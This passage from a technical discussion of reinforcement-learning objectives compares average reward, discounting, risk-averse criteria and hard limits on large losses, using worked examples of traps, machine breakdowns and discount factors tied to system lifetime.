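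An early phase of uncertain length can also affect the score. The earlier agent, which loses 1,000 per step in S and leaves with probability 0.001 at each step, has a gain of 1. With θ = −0.001, however, its score is about −999, almost the same as if it never left, because the rare runs in which it stays very long dominate the expectation. The score is 1 only if |θ| is below about a millionth. An early loss therefore does not affect the score if it has a fixed upper limit, but it can if only its expected size is finite.

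Bäuerle and colleagues note that the unichain condition may be too weak for risk-sensitive problems. They assume that the possible next states overlap whatever the current state and action, which rules out traps. The formula still gives the scores above, but the theorems on optimal policies do not cover the running example.

Combining risk aversion with discounting causes a different problem. Pitera and Stettner (2026) explain in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* that the optimal policy is then usually not stationary. At step $n$, the agent acts like a new agent with risk parameter $\theta\gamma^n$, so it gradually becomes risk-neutral. With θ = −1 and γ = 0.99, the parameter is about −0.00004 after 1,000 steps. This agent would refuse Gamble on the first day and accept it 1,000 steps later.

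### Limits on large losses

In the last row of the table, safety is a limit instead of a term in a sum. Only Careful meets a limit below 1 percent on the probability of ever falling a million behind. A limit of 5 percent also allows Gamble, so a second objective is needed to choose between them. Maximizing the gain would select Careful, and discounting at γ = 0.99 would select Gamble.

What the limit excludes depends on how the designer defines a loss. A broken machine earns 0, which is not a negative reward, so Gamble cannot violate a limit that covers only negative rewards. Such a limit excludes the first-day disaster but not the trap.

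Control engineers often impose stricter limits that the system must be certain to respect. Reinhardt and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to add an infinite penalty for any state or action outside a permitted set. Unlike any finite early loss, an infinite penalty does not shrink toward zero when divided by the number of steps. The method works only from states where some policy is certain to keep the system within the permitted set forever. From any other state, the expected cost is infinite whatever the agent does.

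An infinite penalty, like the flag, cannot rank policies if they all risk a violation. Permitting a small probability of violation does not help over an endless run either if the machine in W breaks with a probability of 10⁻¹² per step whatever the agent does. Over a billion steps, however, the machine has only a 0.1 percent chance of breaking. A designer who wants to allow for unavoidable risks therefore has to state a period as well as a probability. The anytime constraints and reward machines described earlier require similar choices about budgets and about which events count as violations.

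### What the designer has to know

| Objective | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|
| Gain | No parameter, but knowledge of which transitions are impossible, and so which states are traps |
| Bias and Blackwell optimality | The same, and rewards exact enough to show which gains are equal |
| Discounting | A discount factor |
| Finite horizon | The number of steps |
| Weighted sum | A discount factor and a weight |
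| Risk-averse average | A degree of risk aversion, and knowledge of which transitions are impossible |
| Limit on large losses | A definition of harm, a permitted probability, the transition probabilities and a second objective |

The first row gives a strong argument for using the average reward in continuing tasks, because the gain has no parameter that somebody could set wrongly. A discount factor very close to 1 can make learning unstable, and Kazemi and colleagues point out that it can also make the values of good and bad actions hard to tell apart. At γ = 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, Careful and Reckless have values of about ten billion that differ by only a million. A neural network with a relative error of one part in a thousand could not reliably tell which is better.

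Choosing a long horizon has the same weakness. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that, for any number of steps $N$, a policy can be optimal for more than $N$ steps and still be far from the best gain. In its example, the process moves between two states in the same way under two policies, but one policy earns 1 per step in the first state, where the process starts, and the other earns 1 per step in the second. If the process leaves the first state with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per step and returns with a probability of 10⁻⁷, the first policy has the higher expected total for about 3.7 million steps, but its gain is 1/6, compared with 5/6 for the second. Comparing their expected totals over a million steps would therefore favor the wrong policy for a system that runs forever.

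For a system with a limited life, however, the first policy may be the right one, which is the reason to count transients. If the process with hourly decisions that Reinhardt and colleagues describe has a 70 percent chance of lasting 20 years, its discount factor is about 0.999998. In the running example, Careful is best at that discount factor. It would still be best if the expected lifetime were 400 times shorter or 2,000 times longer, so a rough estimate of the lifetime is enough.

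The estimate has to be in steps, though. A router that makes a thousand decisions per second, with the same chance of lasting 20 years, has a discount factor of about 1 − 6 × 10⁻¹³, which favours Upgrade. This is reasonable if the million stands for lost traffic, which the router soon makes up, but the router's speed does not justify accepting the loss if it stands for an injury.

A single discount factor also assumes that the agent's actions do not affect whether the system survives. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that discounting can misrepresent the system's lifetime when they do. Gamble is such a case, so a designer has to model the breakdown as a state, as the example does, instead of including it in γ.

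The advantage of constraints is that no amount of ordinary reward can make up for a large harm. With a limit below 1 percent, Careful is the only permitted action whatever discount factor the designer uses for the second objective, and a higher reward for Gamble or a better result from Upgrade would not change that. But somebody has to identify the harms beforehand and estimate their probabilities. If Gamble's 1 percent risk were estimated at 0.5 percent, Gamble would pass a limit of 0.8 percent. Checking the true figure would take hundreds of trials, each of which could permanently break a machine.
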